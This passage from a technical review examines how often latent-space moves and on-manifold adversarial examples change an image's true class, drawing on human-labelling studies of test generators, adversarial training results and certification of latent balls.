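Some images have no label that everyone accepts. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deliberately made such images in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. In one method, they steered a diffusion model towards digits that one classifier would label, for example, a 3 and another a 7. They asked 400 people which digit each image showed, with no option for "none". They excluded 154 people who failed hidden checks, which left 116,715 answers for 19,943 images.

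For more than half of the images, the entropy of the answers was clearly above zero. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. With about six answers per image, a single mistaken answer is enough to raise it, so this alone doesn't prove real disagreement.

Wei and colleagues got better evidence from a further experiment, in which they trained networks to predict people's answers. Networks tuned to one person predicted that person's answers about 5 percentage points better than networks tuned to the whole group, and individual tuning helped for 241 of the 246 people. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from stable differences in how people read digits. Asking more people would measure this disagreement more precisely but would not remove it.

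If half the people read an image as a 3 and half as a 7, a certificate for either digit contradicts half of them. A majority vote hides this problem because it turns a narrow split into a single label. Results are more informative if they include the share of people who chose each class and count evenly split images separately from those whose label was preserved or changed.

### Machines as substitutes for people

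A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can answer the same questions for less money. Fazlija and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate images on their five-point scale. They estimate that rating 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a study with people. GPT-4o gave a positive rating to 95.8% of unaltered photographs and a negative one to between 89% and 95% of images from four of the attacks. But it gave a negative rating to only 61% of images from ACA and 29% from AdvPP, the two attacks whose alterations people also found hardest to spot. Fazlija and colleagues recommend it only as a first screen. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

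That test concerned alterations, not class labels. Sivakumar and colleagues come closer to checking labels by using an object detector, OWL-ViT, to confirm that the true class is still in the picture. The detector agreed with people on 521 of 699 images (75%). Its errors, 99 in one direction and 79 in the other, nearly cancel out, so its overall rate of finding the true class would differ from people's by only 3 percentage points. An accurate overall rate is therefore weak evidence that a machine can label individual images correctly.

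On other tasks, agreement with people depends heavily on the model. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), which studies how image generators arrange objects, compared four vision-language models with people on 2,400 generated images. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.47 to 0.81. In *BabyVision* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash agreed with human annotators on 269 of 280 images (96.1%). This task was easier because the model was given a correct solution to each visual puzzle and had to compare it with the solution drawn on the image.

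Even 96% accuracy would be too low to measure how often a rare event occurs. Suppose that the label changes in 20 of 1,000 images and that a model classifies 96% of both changed and unchanged images correctly. It will flag about 19 of the changed images and 39 of the unchanged ones, so about two thirds of the flagged images will be false positives. The model is still useful as a filter, because people can check 58 images quickly.

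A vision-language model may be less accurate on attacked images than on clean photographs. An attack selects images that one neural network misclassifies, and the vision-language model may misclassify some of them for the same reason. Its accuracy on clean photographs is therefore weak evidence of how well it can check an attack. People should label a random sample of the attacked images that the model did not flag, because any label changes it missed will be among the unflagged images.

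## How often people see a different class after a latent move

Most of the measurements come from software testing, where several groups have built tools to find images that a classifier gets wrong. The tools search a generator's latent space until the classifier's answer changes. Because the image's true class may have changed too, some of these groups asked people to label the results. Among the images in which people recognised a class, the share that still showed the original class ranged from 9% to 100%, depending on the tool, the dataset and the classifier.

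### Searching for the nearest change of answer

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, describe SINVAD, a tool that first appeared in 2020. Its VAE encodes a real image, and a genetic algorithm searches for the closest code at which the classifier gives a different answer. The algorithm creates a population of codes by adding random noise to the original. It keeps the codes closest to the original that change the answer, recombines them, and resets some of their entries to the original values.

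They expected these images to confuse people as well. If the classifier is accurate on realistic images and the search can reach only realistic images, the search has to make the picture itself ambiguous and cannot rely on changes that people would overlook. If this is right, most of the images lie near the true boundary, and few are clear classifier errors.

The researchers ran SINVAD on 100 handwritten digits and 100 handwritten letters, and applied two pixel attacks to each original for comparison. About 300 people per dataset rated how much each image resembled the original class and the rival class, on a scale from 1 to 5. The confusion score is 5 minus the difference between the two ratings, so it is highest when an image resembles both classes equally.

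SINVAD's version was more confusing than the original and both pixel-attacked versions for 55% of digits and 58% of letters. People also took longer over its digits, averaging 7.2 seconds compared with 6.1 for unaltered ones. This is good evidence that latent moves change what people see more than pixel attacks do.

The confusion score doesn't give a rate of label change, though, because a clear 7 and a 7 that has become a clear 9 both score 1. Kang and colleagues also add the two ratings to check that the images are recognisable, but the sum is 6 in both cases. The signed difference between the ratings does distinguish the two cases, and by that measure SINVAD's images were more evenly balanced between the two classes than those from the pixel attacks.

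A VAE can also change the class before the search begins. With very short codes, the VAEs in this study rebuilt one 7 as a 3, a 9 or a 4. On small photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a classifier correctly classified 67.4% of the originals, 59.5% of those rebuilt by an advanced VAE and 32.6% of those rebuilt by a simple one. Blurring probably explains much of the drop in accuracy.

### Recognisable images of the wrong class

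In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella compared SINVAD with four other tools. One of them, Feature Perturbations, changes the output of a generator's first layers instead of the latent code. Every MNIST or SVHN search was meant to start from a 5, and every ImageNet search from a pizza. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet. Two people labelled each image.

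The table shows the percentage of images that people recognised as valid and, after the slash, the percentage of valid images that kept their class. Both percentages exclude images on which the two people disagreed.

| Tool | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | Latent code | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Generator's first layers | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
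| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

On MNIST, people recognised a digit in nearly every image from the two generator-based tools, but only a little over half of those digits were still a 5. The share was lower for SINVAD on SVHN, where people recognised a house number in 67 images and only about six of those still showed a 5. The ImageNet figures are less reliable, since SINVAD's 83% is five images out of six.

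Latent moves may not explain all of the SVHN result. DLFuzz makes slight pixel changes that should rarely turn one digit into another, yet half of its valid SVHN images did not keep their label. SVHN photographs are small and often include part of a neighbouring digit, so people may disagree with the dataset's label even for an unaltered image. Asking people to label the unaltered photographs would have shown how often that happens.

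Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs that check validity automatically. Both use a VAE trained on the same data as the classifier and reject an image if the VAE reconstructs it badly. Their verdicts on validity matched people's 78% of the time. But they accepted all of SINVAD's SVHN images, most of which no longer showed a 5. A neat 1 that used to be a 5 resembles the training data as much as any other 1, so these checks provide no evidence about whether the label was preserved.

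The programs are also unreliable at telling valid images from invalid ones. They rejected almost all of DeepJanus's SVHN images, which are black and white, although people recognised a house number in 61% of them. On ImageNet they accepted every image, including four SINVAD images that people rejected.

### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models compared

Maryam and colleagues ran the same search on all three kinds of generator. They produced 100 starting images per task with each one and kept those that the classifier labelled as expected. The VAE encoded real test images and received no class. The GAN and the diffusion model, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, started from random codes and did receive the class, which the diffusion model got as a text prompt. The search works as follows:

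1. Add random noise to the starting code to make 25 new codes.
2. Generate their images, and compare the classifier's confidence in the expected class with its confidence in the strongest rival.
3. Stop if the classifier gets any of the images wrong.
4. Otherwise keep the ten codes with the smallest margins, recombine them, add more noise and return to step 2, for up to 250 rounds.

The small step scales the noise to one ten-thousandth of the range of values in the generator's codes, and the large step to one thousandth. The step doubles whenever a round brings no improvement. For a standard normal code, the large step starts at about 0.01 per entry. A move of this size is roughly 0.1 long for the GAN's 100-number MNIST codes but more than 1 for the diffusion model's 16,384-number codes.

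In all, 364 people took part, and two of them judged each image. Each cell in the table gives the number of images that changed the classifier's answer, the number of those that people found valid, and the number of valid ones that kept their class.

| Task | Generator | Small step | Large step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 4 / 2 / 2 | 99 / 73 / 36 |
| | GAN | 8 / 6 / 5 | 96 / 67 / 42 |
| | Diffusion | 44 / 20 / 6 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
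| SVHN | VAE | 33 / 17 / 7 | 66 / 26 / 8 |
| | GAN | 36 / 11 / 5 | 83 / 30 / 15 |
| | Diffusion | 66 / 26 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 32 / 17 / 5 | 39 / 12 / 4 |
| | GAN | 46 / 21 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 |
| | Diffusion | 78 / 47 / 29 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | VAE | 14 / 11 / 9 | 14 / 14 / 9 |
| | GAN | 85 / 63 / 23 | 85 / 71 / 23 |
| | Diffusion | 86 / 79 / 39 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
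| ImageNet, pizza | VAE | 25 / 23 / 21 | 25 / 20 / 15 |
| | GAN | 87 / 77 / 36 | 99 / 86 / 44 |
| | Diffusion | 71 / 70 / 65 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

For the VAE on MNIST with the large step, people confirmed 36 of the 99 errors that a tester would report from the classifier's answers alone. For the diffusion model, they confirmed 12 of 87. Across all five tasks, people confirmed 271 of 715 apparent errors (38%) with the small step and 363 of 1,104 (33%) with the large one.

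Not all the remaining images changed class. In some, neither person recognised a class, and in others only one did. An image counted as valid if both people saw some class in it, so the valid images that lost their label may include a few that one person read as a 7 and the other as a 1.

Images did not reliably keep the class given to the generator. With the large step on MNIST, 25 of the GAN's 67 valid digits and 23 of the diffusion model's 35 did not match the requested class. Such mistakes seem much rarer on random codes, where *Verification of Neural Networks* reports 4 out of 100. But the MNIST search looks for disagreement with the requested class, so it also picks out the generator's own mistakes.

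The diffusion model's results are also harder to interpret because the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt, was 3.5 for the starting images but only 1.4 during the search. An image could therefore have drifted away from its class without any change to its latent code.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the diffusion model still produced the most images that kept their class. Maryam and colleagues report that it produced up to 32 times as many as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts were 37 and 5, which is about seven times as many, or 32 more images. Its results also varied between classes, so a radius that is safe for one class may be too large for another. With the large step, 63 of 73 valid pizza images kept their class, compared with 46 of 82 valid teddy bear images.

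They found no clear evidence that the larger step made images less likely to keep their class. Over all tasks, 55% of valid images kept their class with the small step and 53% with the large one. But both searches stop as soon as the classifier's prediction changes, so a larger step may only reach that change sooner. The two groups also come from different starting images, because the small step often failed to change the prediction. On MNIST, it did so for only 4 of the VAE's 99 starting images.

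### Why these are not rates for a latent ball

These studies kept only images for which the classifier's answer had changed. An accurate classifier's answer often changes because the class really has changed, so label changes are far more common among these images than among images produced by latent moves in general.

Suppose that 1% of the moves in a latent ball change the true label, and that the classifier follows 95% of those changes but wrongly changes its answer on 1% of the other moves. Then about 49% of the images on which it changes its answer show a new class. If it were wrong on only 0.1% of the other moves, the figure would be 91%. So the MNIST results, where about half of the valid images kept their class, are compatible with a ball in which 99% of moves keep the true label.

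Label changes, like generator mistakes, make up more of the apparent errors as classifiers improve. Riccio and Tonella report a related result from their earlier work, in which images that fooled a good classifier were more likely to be invalid than images that fooled a poor one.

The counts also don't show how far a code can move before people see a different class. In the search by Maryam and colleagues, moves accumulate over many rounds and the step can double repeatedly. The only limit is that each entry of the code must stay within the range seen in training. The codes of two images in the same cell of the table may therefore have moved very different distances, so one cannot use the counts to estimate the distance to the true boundary.

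The counts also exclude images whose validity people disagreed about, as well as every invariance failure.

### Moving codes towards the average

Buzhinsky and colleagues did not measure whether shrinking latent codes helps to preserve the true label. Merabishvili and colleagues come closer to doing so. They use StyleGAN2, a GAN that first converts z into an intermediate code w. A technique called truncation then replaces w with

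w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w̄ is the average code. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0.6 the code moves 40% of the way to the average.

To produce test images, they mixed the truncated code with a code for another class and searched for the smallest share of that second code that changed the classifier's answer. They collected 25 such images for each value of ψ. Two annotators saw each image with its original class and decided whether it was a valid example, settling disagreements by discussion. The table shows the share of images the annotators accepted.

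| ψ | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no truncation) | 44% | 92% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 96% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 100% | 64% |

On MNIST, the increase from 44% to 80% is a rise from 11 images to 20. The 95% confidence intervals are about 24% to 65% and 59% to 93%, and ψ = 0.6 was the best of five settings tried. The general trend is plausible, and CIFAR-10 shows a weaker version of it, but the samples are too small to determine the best value of ψ. Part of the improvement may also come from fewer scribbles, which the annotators would have rejected too.

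Truncation also makes the images more alike. The average perceptual distance between accepted MNIST images fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. A certificate for truncated codes would probably cover fewer styles of handwriting.

Merabishvili and colleagues' second method used no rival code and lowered ψ until the classifier's prediction changed. The annotators accepted 19 of 25 images on MNIST, all 25 on Fashion-MNIST and 16 of 25 on CIFAR-10. So even a move towards the average can produce an image that people don't accept as the original class, although some of these images may have been poor from the start.

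### Changing the generator instead of the code

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* presents HyNeA, which trains an extra network to adjust the diffusion model's internal values until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. It penalizes pixel changes and keeps the starting noise fixed. This is not strictly a latent move, but the study compares HyNeA with two methods that do change codes, Mimicry, which mixes the StyleGAN codes of two classes, and GIFTbench, the diffusion search of Maryam and colleagues.

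Twenty people judged whether ImageNet-style pictures still contained an object of the original class, and could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with counting "unsure" as half a "yes". If so, the answers were as follows.

| Method | Yes | Unsure | No | Published label preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 77.5% | 2.5% | 20% | 78.7% |
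| Mimicry | 25% | 7.5% | 67.5% | 28.7% |
| GIFTbench | 42.5% | 7.5% | 50% | 46.3% |

HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large and probably real, though it is based on only 20 images from each method. HyNeA's images also stayed much closer to their originals, averaging 0.74 to 0.78 on a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images, while Mimicry's averaged about 0.2.

The GIFTbench figure comes from only four pictures of pizzas and teddy bears, so it adds little to the earlier, much larger test of that search. Agreement between people across all the pictures was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

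### Small changes that alter what people see

In the testing studies, the search ends when a classifier changes its answer, and people see the image only afterwards. Perception researchers have instead looked for small changes that alter people's answers.

Gaziv and colleagues used photographs with 150,528 pixel values each. They limited the total change to a straight-line length of 30, or about 0.08 per value if spread evenly and values run from 0 to 1. By their estimate, random changes of this size do not affect which category people see. Blending a photograph towards a picture of the target category by the same distance didn't make people choose that category either. But when they used an adversarially trained network to compute the change, people usually saw a different category.

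The method also worked without carefully selected photographs. People chose the intended category 55% of the time when the starting picture was an arbitrary photograph from the internet or social media, and 70% of the time when it was random noise. They still typically needed about twice as large a change as the network did for the same effect.

It is therefore reasonable to assume that people will see the same class after a small random change, but this assumption fails for small, well-chosen changes. That weakens the case for exempting human vision from the Fawzis' theorem. It is also another reason not to rely on random sampling or straight-line blends to test whether a region contains another class.

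These experiments changed pixels, so their percentages do not apply to latent balls, but the method might. An adversarially trained classifier could guide a search through a latent ball for images that people would label differently. An ordinary classifier would probably be a worse guide, since the pixel changes made with one had almost no effect on people.

A classifier's confidence is weak evidence of where people see the boundary between classes, unless the classifier has learned from human labels. Wei and colleagues generated images that were each meant to resemble two digits, and for roughly 80% of them, at least four fifths of people's answers were one of those two digits. But a standard network's uncertainty about an image was almost unrelated to how much people disagreed about it, with a rank correlation of 0.08. Training on people's answers raised the correlation to 0.74.

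They also used pairs of their individually tuned networks to generate digits that two particular people would read differently, which worked significantly more often than a random baseline. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies a similar approach to facial expressions, with 22,450 answers from 66 people about 1,678 generated faces. It proposes that people place the boundaries between emotions differently. If so, the distance from a latent code to the true boundary depends partly on who is looking, so a ball that contains only 7s for one person may contain a 1 for another.

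## Training classifiers on on-manifold adversarial examples

Adversarial training searches near each training image for a version that the classifier gets wrong, and trains the classifier to give that version the original label. If the search works by changing a latent code, some of the images it finds may show a different class. Because these images still carry the original label, they distort the score in an evaluation and teach the classifier wrong answers in training.

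### The definition, the attack and the training objective

Stutz and colleagues start from a definition that rules these images out. Let x be an image with label y, and let p(y | x̃) be the probability of y for a changed image x̃ under the true data distribution. Then x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

They use the second condition to dispute Tsipras and colleagues' theoretical argument that accuracy and robustness conflict. In a simplified version, the label y is +1 or −1 and each input has two numbers. The first equals y 90% of the time, and the second comes from a normal distribution with mean 3y and variance 1. The attacker may shift the second number by 6. Shifting the second number in the input (−1, 3), whose label is +1, gives (−1, −3), for which the label −1 is about 590 million times as probable as +1. The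 attacker has changed the true label, so a classifier that predicts −1 for the shifted input is correct.

For real images nobody knows p, so Stutz and colleagues protect the label in another way. They train a separate VAE-GAN for each class, which is a VAE whose decoder also has to fool a GAN's discriminator. The encoder turns x into a code z of ten numbers, and the attack looks for the change ζ that maximises

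L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with |ζᵢ| ≤ 0.3 for every entry i.

L is the training loss, which is large when the classifier gives y a low probability. The attack takes 40 gradient steps from each of five random starts. It keeps every entry of the moved code between −2 and 2, which avoids rare codes that seldom appeared in the decoder's training. About 37% of random ten-number codes have at least one entry outside that range.

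The class-specific decoders are the main protection against label changes, because the limit of 0.3 per entry is looser than it seems. Changing all ten entries of a code by 0.3 moves it a distance of 0.95, and a typical code has a length of only 3.2. If 1% of the codes for a class produced images of something else, the isoperimetric inequality for box-shaped regions implies that moves within the limit could produce such an image from at least 2% of codes.

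Training then solves

min over w of Σₙ max over |ζᵢ| ≤ 0.3 of L(f(dec(zₙ + ζ); w), yₙ),

where w stands for the classifier's weights and zₙ is the code of training image n. At each step, the attack finds the worst move against the current classifier, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting image. Half of the training images are unaltered.

### Results with exact and learned generators

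FONTS, the synthetic dataset, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears and resizes each letter and rotates it by up to 90 degrees either way. The latent attack changes the six numbers that control these transformations but not the letter itself, so the label should stay correct. There may be a few exceptions, because an H turned on its side looks much like an I with serifs.

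Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 250 to 40,000 images and averaged five runs for each training set size. They reported the test errors only in graphs. On FONTS, latent adversarial training reduced the test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. The benefit remained when they replaced the exact generator with the learned VAE-GANs.

The benefit was smaller but still clear on EMNIST handwritten digits. It diminished further on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and on CelebA, where the task was to tell male from female faces. Most of the CelebA attack images did not look realistic.

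They attribute this decline to the generators. The datasets also differ in difficulty, but another experiment supports the explanation. In that experiment, the attack shifted, sheared, resized and rotated the real training images instead of using a generator. Training on these images restored the benefit on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and it worked better than applying the same transformations at random. So searching for hard images helps if the images are realistic and the transformations are too mild to change the class.

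### Dual manifold adversarial training

Lin, Lau and colleagues extended the method to photographs in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020). They selected 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes and trained a StyleGAN on the training set. They then searched for the code that best reproduced each photograph and replaced the photograph with the generated copy. They call the resulting dataset On-Manifold ImageNet because the generator can produce every image in it exactly.

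Dual manifold adversarial training sums two losses for each image, one from the worst pixel change of up to 4/255 and one from the worst latent change of up to 0.02 per entry. The table compares this method with training on only one kind of attack. All the networks trained on the generated copies, and the last column shows their accuracy on the original test photographs.

| Training | Generated copies | Under pixel attack | Under latent attack | Original photographs |
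|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 67.2% |
| Pixel attack | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 71.1% |
| Latent attack, one step | 80.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 79.2% |
| Latent attack, five steps | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 73.9% |
| Both attacks | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 74.7% |

Latent training made the networks more accurate but gave them almost no protection against pixel attacks. Pixel training gave little protection against latent attacks. Dual training kept most of both benefits and also helped against attacks not seen in training. For example, accuracy under simulated fog was 31.8% after dual training, compared with 19.8% after pixel training alone.

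The images in this dataset lie exactly on the StyleGAN's manifold, but their labels are inexact because each copy inherits the label of its photograph, even if the copy is poor. The StyleGAN is not given a class, so only the limit of 0.02 keeps a latent move from changing the image's class, and Lin and colleagues do not report asking people whether any did. The best network's latent accuracy of 27.5% could therefore understate how often it is right.

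The weaker one-step attack produced the more accurate classifier, perhaps because the five-step attack more often changes what the picture shows, or because its images are less typical of photographs. In the Stutz experiments on FONTS and EMNIST, which used class-specific generators, the strength of the latent attack made little difference. That fits the first explanation, but the datasets are too different for the comparison to be conclusive.

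### Generators compared with principal directions

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of staying near the manifold. The first changes the latent code of a class-conditional generator by at most 1 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets in the table. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

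| Dataset | Training | Unaltered test images | Under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.8% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | Latent attack | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.8% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent attack | 78.9% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 67.3% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Latent attack | 45.2% | 10.8% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, latent training greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their VAE was too weak for CIFAR-10, where even a small change to a latent code blurred the image. The classifier was therefore trained on blurred images but tested on sharp ones. This agrees with the finding that the benefit of latent training depends on the generator.

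The second method needs no generator. For each class, it finds the directions in pixel space along which the training images vary most, and allows the attack to change an image only along those directions. The total pixel change has a length of at most 0.5, so the changed images, called eigenspace adversarial examples, stay close to the originals and should rarely change class. But the allowed region is flat, unlike the real manifold, so it can contain images that no camera would produce.

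A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so it can vary in 3,072 directions. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 12% when the attack used the 500 directions with the most variation, and to 22% when it used the 500 with the least. Training against attacks in the 100 directions with the most variation gave a test accuracy of 96.17%.

The size of this improvement is unclear. The paper reports 92.14% accuracy for the ordinary network and 95.71% for the adversarially trained one. These figures look swapped, because adversarial training normally lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the paper's own CIFAR-100 results show the same drop. If they are, the improvement was about half a percentage point rather than four. Eigenspace training did not improve robustness to ordinary pixel attacks.

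A simplified model with normally distributed data suggests why latent and pixel training protect against different attacks. Adversarial training makes the model expect more variation than the data really has. If the data varies by λ in some direction, pixel training multiplies this variance by

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)),

where L is a constant that shrinks as the allowed move grows. Latent training multiplies every variance on the manifold by the same factor,

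1/2 + 1/L + √(1/4 + 1/L).

With L = 4 in both formulas, pixel training multiplies a variance of 0.1 by about 4.7 but a variance of 10 by only 1.05. Latent training multiplies both by 1.46. Pixel training therefore prepares a classifier mainly for changes along directions in which real images hardly vary, and leaves it exposed to changes along directions in which they vary a lot. In this model, a moved point always keeps its label, so the model cannot predict what happens when the label changes.

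### Is on-manifold robustness the same as generalization?

Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", meaning the ability to classify new images correctly. They reason that images on the manifold can occur in the data, so a misclassified one is an ordinary test error. In their experiments, more training data lowered both the test error and the success rate of latent attacks. This pattern was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST, and it held for several attacks and network designs.

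But test error is the probability of drawing a misclassified image, while on-manifold robustness depends on how many images have a misclassified one nearby. For a given test error, the isoperimetric inequality gives a minimum for the fraction of images near an error, but the true fraction can be much higher. On the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, for example, errors were too rare for random testing to find but still lay close to typical points.

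A classifier can have a low attack success rate and still have a high test error. Stutz and colleagues measure the success rate only on images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. In the extreme case, a classifier labels every image "7", so no attack can change its output and the success rate is zero, although its test error is about 90%.

Real training methods can also make a classifier more robust but less accurate. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, training with the five-step latent attack produced a more robust but less accurate network than training with the one-step attack. Another version of dual training used TRADES, a loss that balances accuracy against keeping the classifier's output steady. Its accuracy was 73.2% on unaltered images, compared with 74.7% for ordinary training, and 26.8% under latent attack, compared with 0.3%. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues'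 method raised accuracy under latent attack by 23 percentage points but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 13.

The claim therefore holds as a correlation within one training method as the amount of data grows. Making a classifier more robust to a learned generator's images won't necessarily make it more accurate on real ones.

### When the training ball crosses the true boundary

Suppose the ball around a code for a 7 also contains codes for a 1. If the attack picks one of those, the classifier sees a picture of a 1, but the loss still uses the label 7. A classifier that correctly answers "1" then gets a large loss, and training pushes it towards "7".

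The attack searches for the largest loss, which steers it toward pictures that no longer show the labeled digit. If the label is 7, a good classifier's loss is largest on pictures that most clearly show something else. A better classifier also makes fewer real errors for the attack to find instead.

Suppose that, in the earlier example with the sign of z and a radius of 0.5, the classifier is perfect at this point in training. The attack moves every positive code down by 0.5 and every negative code up by 0.5. Codes between −0.5 and 0.5 cross the boundary, so 38% of the attack images get the wrong label. These images all land within 0.5 of the boundary, where they make up 56% of the attack images. Even with one unaltered image for every attack image, 36% of the labels in this band are wrong.

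Random labelling mistakes are spread over the whole dataset, so correct examples usually outnumber them everywhere. Here, a classifier trained only on the attack images receives more wrong labels than right ones in the region where it has to learn the boundary. These proportions would change during training, because the attack changes as the classifier does. But the training objective favours a misplaced boundary, since the classifier that switched at −0.5 had a lower corrupted-instance risk than the perfect one.

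*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the general problem. Keeping an image's assigned label after changing the image adds label noise to the training set if and only if the change alters the probabilities of the image's true labels.

Adversarial training can also make existing labelling mistakes worse, as *FrameShield* (2025) argues for detecting unusual events in video. Its labels come from an automatic procedure that is sometimes wrong. If a normal clip is labelled "anomaly", the attack makes the clip look even more normal, but the network is still trained to call it an anomaly. The same could happen in latent training when a poor inversion turns a 7 into a 1 before the attack begins. The attack would then make the 1 clearer, and the classifier would still be trained to call it a 7.

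No published study seems to have counted how many wrong labels latent adversarial training creates, or measured how the effect of those labels grows with the radius. The closest experiment is in Stutz, Hein and Schiele's *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They replaced the class-specific generators with one VAE-GAN for all classes and reduced the perturbation limit from 0.3 to 0.1 per entry to keep the labels correct. The attack images still crossed class boundaries too often, and test error on both FONTS and EMNIST was slightly higher than after ordinary training.

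Their explanation is plausible. If every image can be labelled, the isoperimetric bound for ten equal classes implies that at least 16% of codes are within 0.1 of another class. However, the shared generator may also have produced worse images than the separate ones, and the experiment used only one radius.

A cleaner test would use Squiggles, where a program can recompute the true label after every move. One network could train on the moved curves with their old labels, and another on the same curves with recomputed labels. Comparing the two at several radii would isolate the effect of the wrong labels. FONTS in its exact form would not work for this test, because its latent attack never changes the letter.

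### Training detectors of generated images

Recent work, such as *Latent Transfer Attack*, uses latent moves mostly for attacks. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* presents an attack that adds the difference between two generated images to the original photograph. This might also help in training, because the classifier would be trained on altered photographs instead of blurred reconstructions, but the label could still change.

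*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* trains detectors on latent attacks. The detectors distinguish generated images from real photographs, so the label "fake" stays correct however far an attack moves the starting noise.

The attack starts from random noise and a prompt such as "photo of" followed by the name of an ImageNet class. It then follows the detector's gradient for up to 100 steps, changing only the noise, until the detector classifies the image as real. The attack sets no explicit limit on how much the noise can change. The researchers collected six images that fooled the detector for each of 1,000 class names, added these 6,000 to the original training set with the label "fake", and trained the detector for 20 more epochs.

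This method is simpler than that of Stutz and colleagues, which repeats the attack as the classifier changes. Here the attack runs once, against a fixed detector, so none of the attacks target the later detector's remaining weaknesses.

The original training set contained only real photographs and images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. The next table shows accuracy on test images from that generator and average accuracy across eight generators. CLIP is a large network trained on pairs of images and captions, and LoRA adjusts such a network by training a small number of added weights.

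| Detector | Training | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Eight generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| ResNet50 | With latent attacks | 84.1% | 74.1% |
| CLIP, last layer only | Ordinary | 95.9% | 79.2% |
| CLIP, last layer only | With latent attacks | 95.3% | 84.1% |
| CLIP with LoRA | With latent attacks | 97.5% | 94.6% |

The better detector also used LoRA, so the rise from 79.2% to 94.6% reflects two changes. The same LoRA detector averaged between 81.8% and 83.5% when trained on pixel attacks instead, so LoRA and extra attack images do not explain the whole gain. The paper does not report results for a detector trained with 6,000 additional images generated from random noise, which would show how much the search contributed.

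Latent training also made the detectors harder to attack. In a test on 100 class names, the attack succeeded in 75% of cases against the original CLIP detector, 57% after latent training of the last layer, and 25% after latent training with LoRA. The detectors that were harder to attack were also more accurate across generators, which agrees with the correlation that Stutz and colleagues found.

On a benchmark of images from newer generators, including FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, the LoRA detector scored 96.8%, compared with 73.5% for the best alternative. The benchmark contains only generated images, so a detector can also raise its score by calling more images fake. On Chameleon, a collection of real and generated images found online, the LoRA detector recognised 90.2% of the real images but only 33.9% of the generated ones.

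ResNet50's accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell by 15 percentage points with latent training, even though every label in that training was correct. Latent training can therefore reduce accuracy for reasons other than label noise, so the accuracy losses in the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, FONTS and EMNIST do not by themselves prove that moved images had the wrong label.

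## Choosing a region whose images share one true label

A latent-ball certificate can agree with the true labels only if its radius is smaller than the distance from the ball's center to the nearest point where the true label changes. Nobody can compute that distance for a learned generator, but a search combined with human labels can show that a radius is too large. Anyone issuing or accepting certificates can run this test first and change the regions that fail.

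### Testing a set of certificates

The test adapts the method that Kindermans and Staats used on Squiggles, with people in place of the geometry program:

1. Draw codes at random from the distribution that the certificates are meant to cover. Show people the image from each code, and set aside any image they can't label.
2. Try to certify the classifier at the chosen radius around each remaining code.
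3. Search each certified ball for an image of another class. Run the search once for each plausible rival class, guided by a model other than the certified classifier.
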